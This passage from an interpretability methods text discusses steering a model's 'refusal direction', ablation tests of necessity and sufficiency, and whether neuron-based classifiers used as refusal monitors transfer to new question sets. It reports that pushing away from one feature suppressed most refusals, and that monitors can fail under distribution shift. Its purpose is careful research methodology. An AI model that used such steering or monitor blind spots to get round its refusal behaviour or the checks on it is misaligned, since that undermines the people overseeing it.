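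Kazei's experiments show that causal evidence for one direction doesn't always rule out others. Kazei found three directions that make Qwen refuse: one from the classifier, one from feature 2191, and one from a direct search for a push that produces refusal openings. The directions are 50° to 81° apart, but pushing along any of them turned about 30% of the wrong answers into refusals. A researcher who had found just one would have had good evidence that it was "the" refusal direction. The three aren't completely independent, since the classifier's direction has a small component along feature 2191, and Kazei attributes its effect to that component.

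When several rules fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. To look for alternatives, they can remove the neurons in the best rule from the table and run the search again. If a rule about other neurons does almost as well, the first rule is at best one of several descriptions of the behaviour.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Ablation can show that a neuron is necessary for an output, given a particular replacement value, but not that it is sufficient. It can also miss a neuron's role when other parts of the network compensate for the ablated neuron, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that this can happen in real networks. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the neuron.

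Geng and colleagues test for both properties in VisionLogic, their method for extracting rules from image classifiers. Suppose a predicate is true for a photograph of a bird, and they suspect that the beak makes it true. They test whether the beak is necessary by replacing it with random noise and checking that the predicate becomes false. They then test whether the beak is sufficient by keeping only the beak, filling the rest of the image with noise, and checking that the predicate is still true.

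They use these tests to link parts of images to predicates, but researchers could use similar tests to link neurons to outputs. They could ablate the neurons in a rule, then restore them and ablate the rest of the layer. They could also copy the neurons' activations into a run without the behaviour, as Naganna and colleagues did for arithmetic.

Kazei's pushes provide some evidence of both kinds for feature 2191. A push towards the feature was enough to produce a refusal opening, though usually not a refusal. A push away from it turned about 70% of refusals into wrong answers, which suggests that the refusals depended on it. But this push was larger than the feature's average activation on refusals, so it did more than remove the feature.

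Large interventions can also change an output by damaging the model. Ma and colleagues added one of their "reasoning features" to the model's internal state at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. The paper's abstract describes the effects of these interventions as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. But the drop isn't good evidence that the feature represents reasoning, because guessing among four answers would score 25%, and the intervention may have kept the model from giving a usable answer. Adding a random vector of the same size would help to show whether the drop is specific to this feature.

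### The case for rules that aren't causal

Defenders of predictive rules can reply that many uses don't require a rule to identify a cause. A refusal monitor, for example, only has to predict refusals. Feature 4314 may be better for this than feature 2191, because it fires on far fewer wrong answers. Even a surface cue can be useful in a monitor if it reliably accompanies the behaviour.

This reply is good only if the relationship still holds where the monitor will be used. To test this, Kazei trained classifiers on one of three question sets to predict whether an answer would be correct, then tested them on the other two without retraining. The table shows how many percentage points the classifiers gained over always predicting the more common outcome.

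| Model | Held-out questions from the same set | Questions from another set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 |

When Kazei trained one of Gemma's classifiers on the study's own questions and tested it on PopQA, a public set of factual questions, it was right only 38.3% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 80.2% of the time. Even Llama's classifiers did worse than this baseline in one of six transfers. Judged by the first column alone, Gemma's classifiers would seem good enough to use.

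Part of Gemma's drop may come from a badly placed threshold, since the share of correct answers differs between the question sets. If so, a few labelled examples from the new set could recover some of the accuracy. The same-set scores may also be a little too high, because Kazei didn't group the study's own questions by the 21 templated files they came from, so near-duplicates could be on both sides of a split. These classifiers combine many neurons, so short rules could transfer better or worse than they do.

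Researchers should test a monitor on the kinds of changes that are likely to occur in use, such as new topics, new users or an updated version of the model. If they can't collect such examples in advance, they can hold out each source of data in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average. Gemma's classifiers beat the baseline in four of six transfers, so a researcher who tried only one of those four would have missed the problem.

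Finding a cause doesn't remove the need for this test. Feature 2191 affects refusals through their first word, so a monitor based on it could miss refusals that begin differently.
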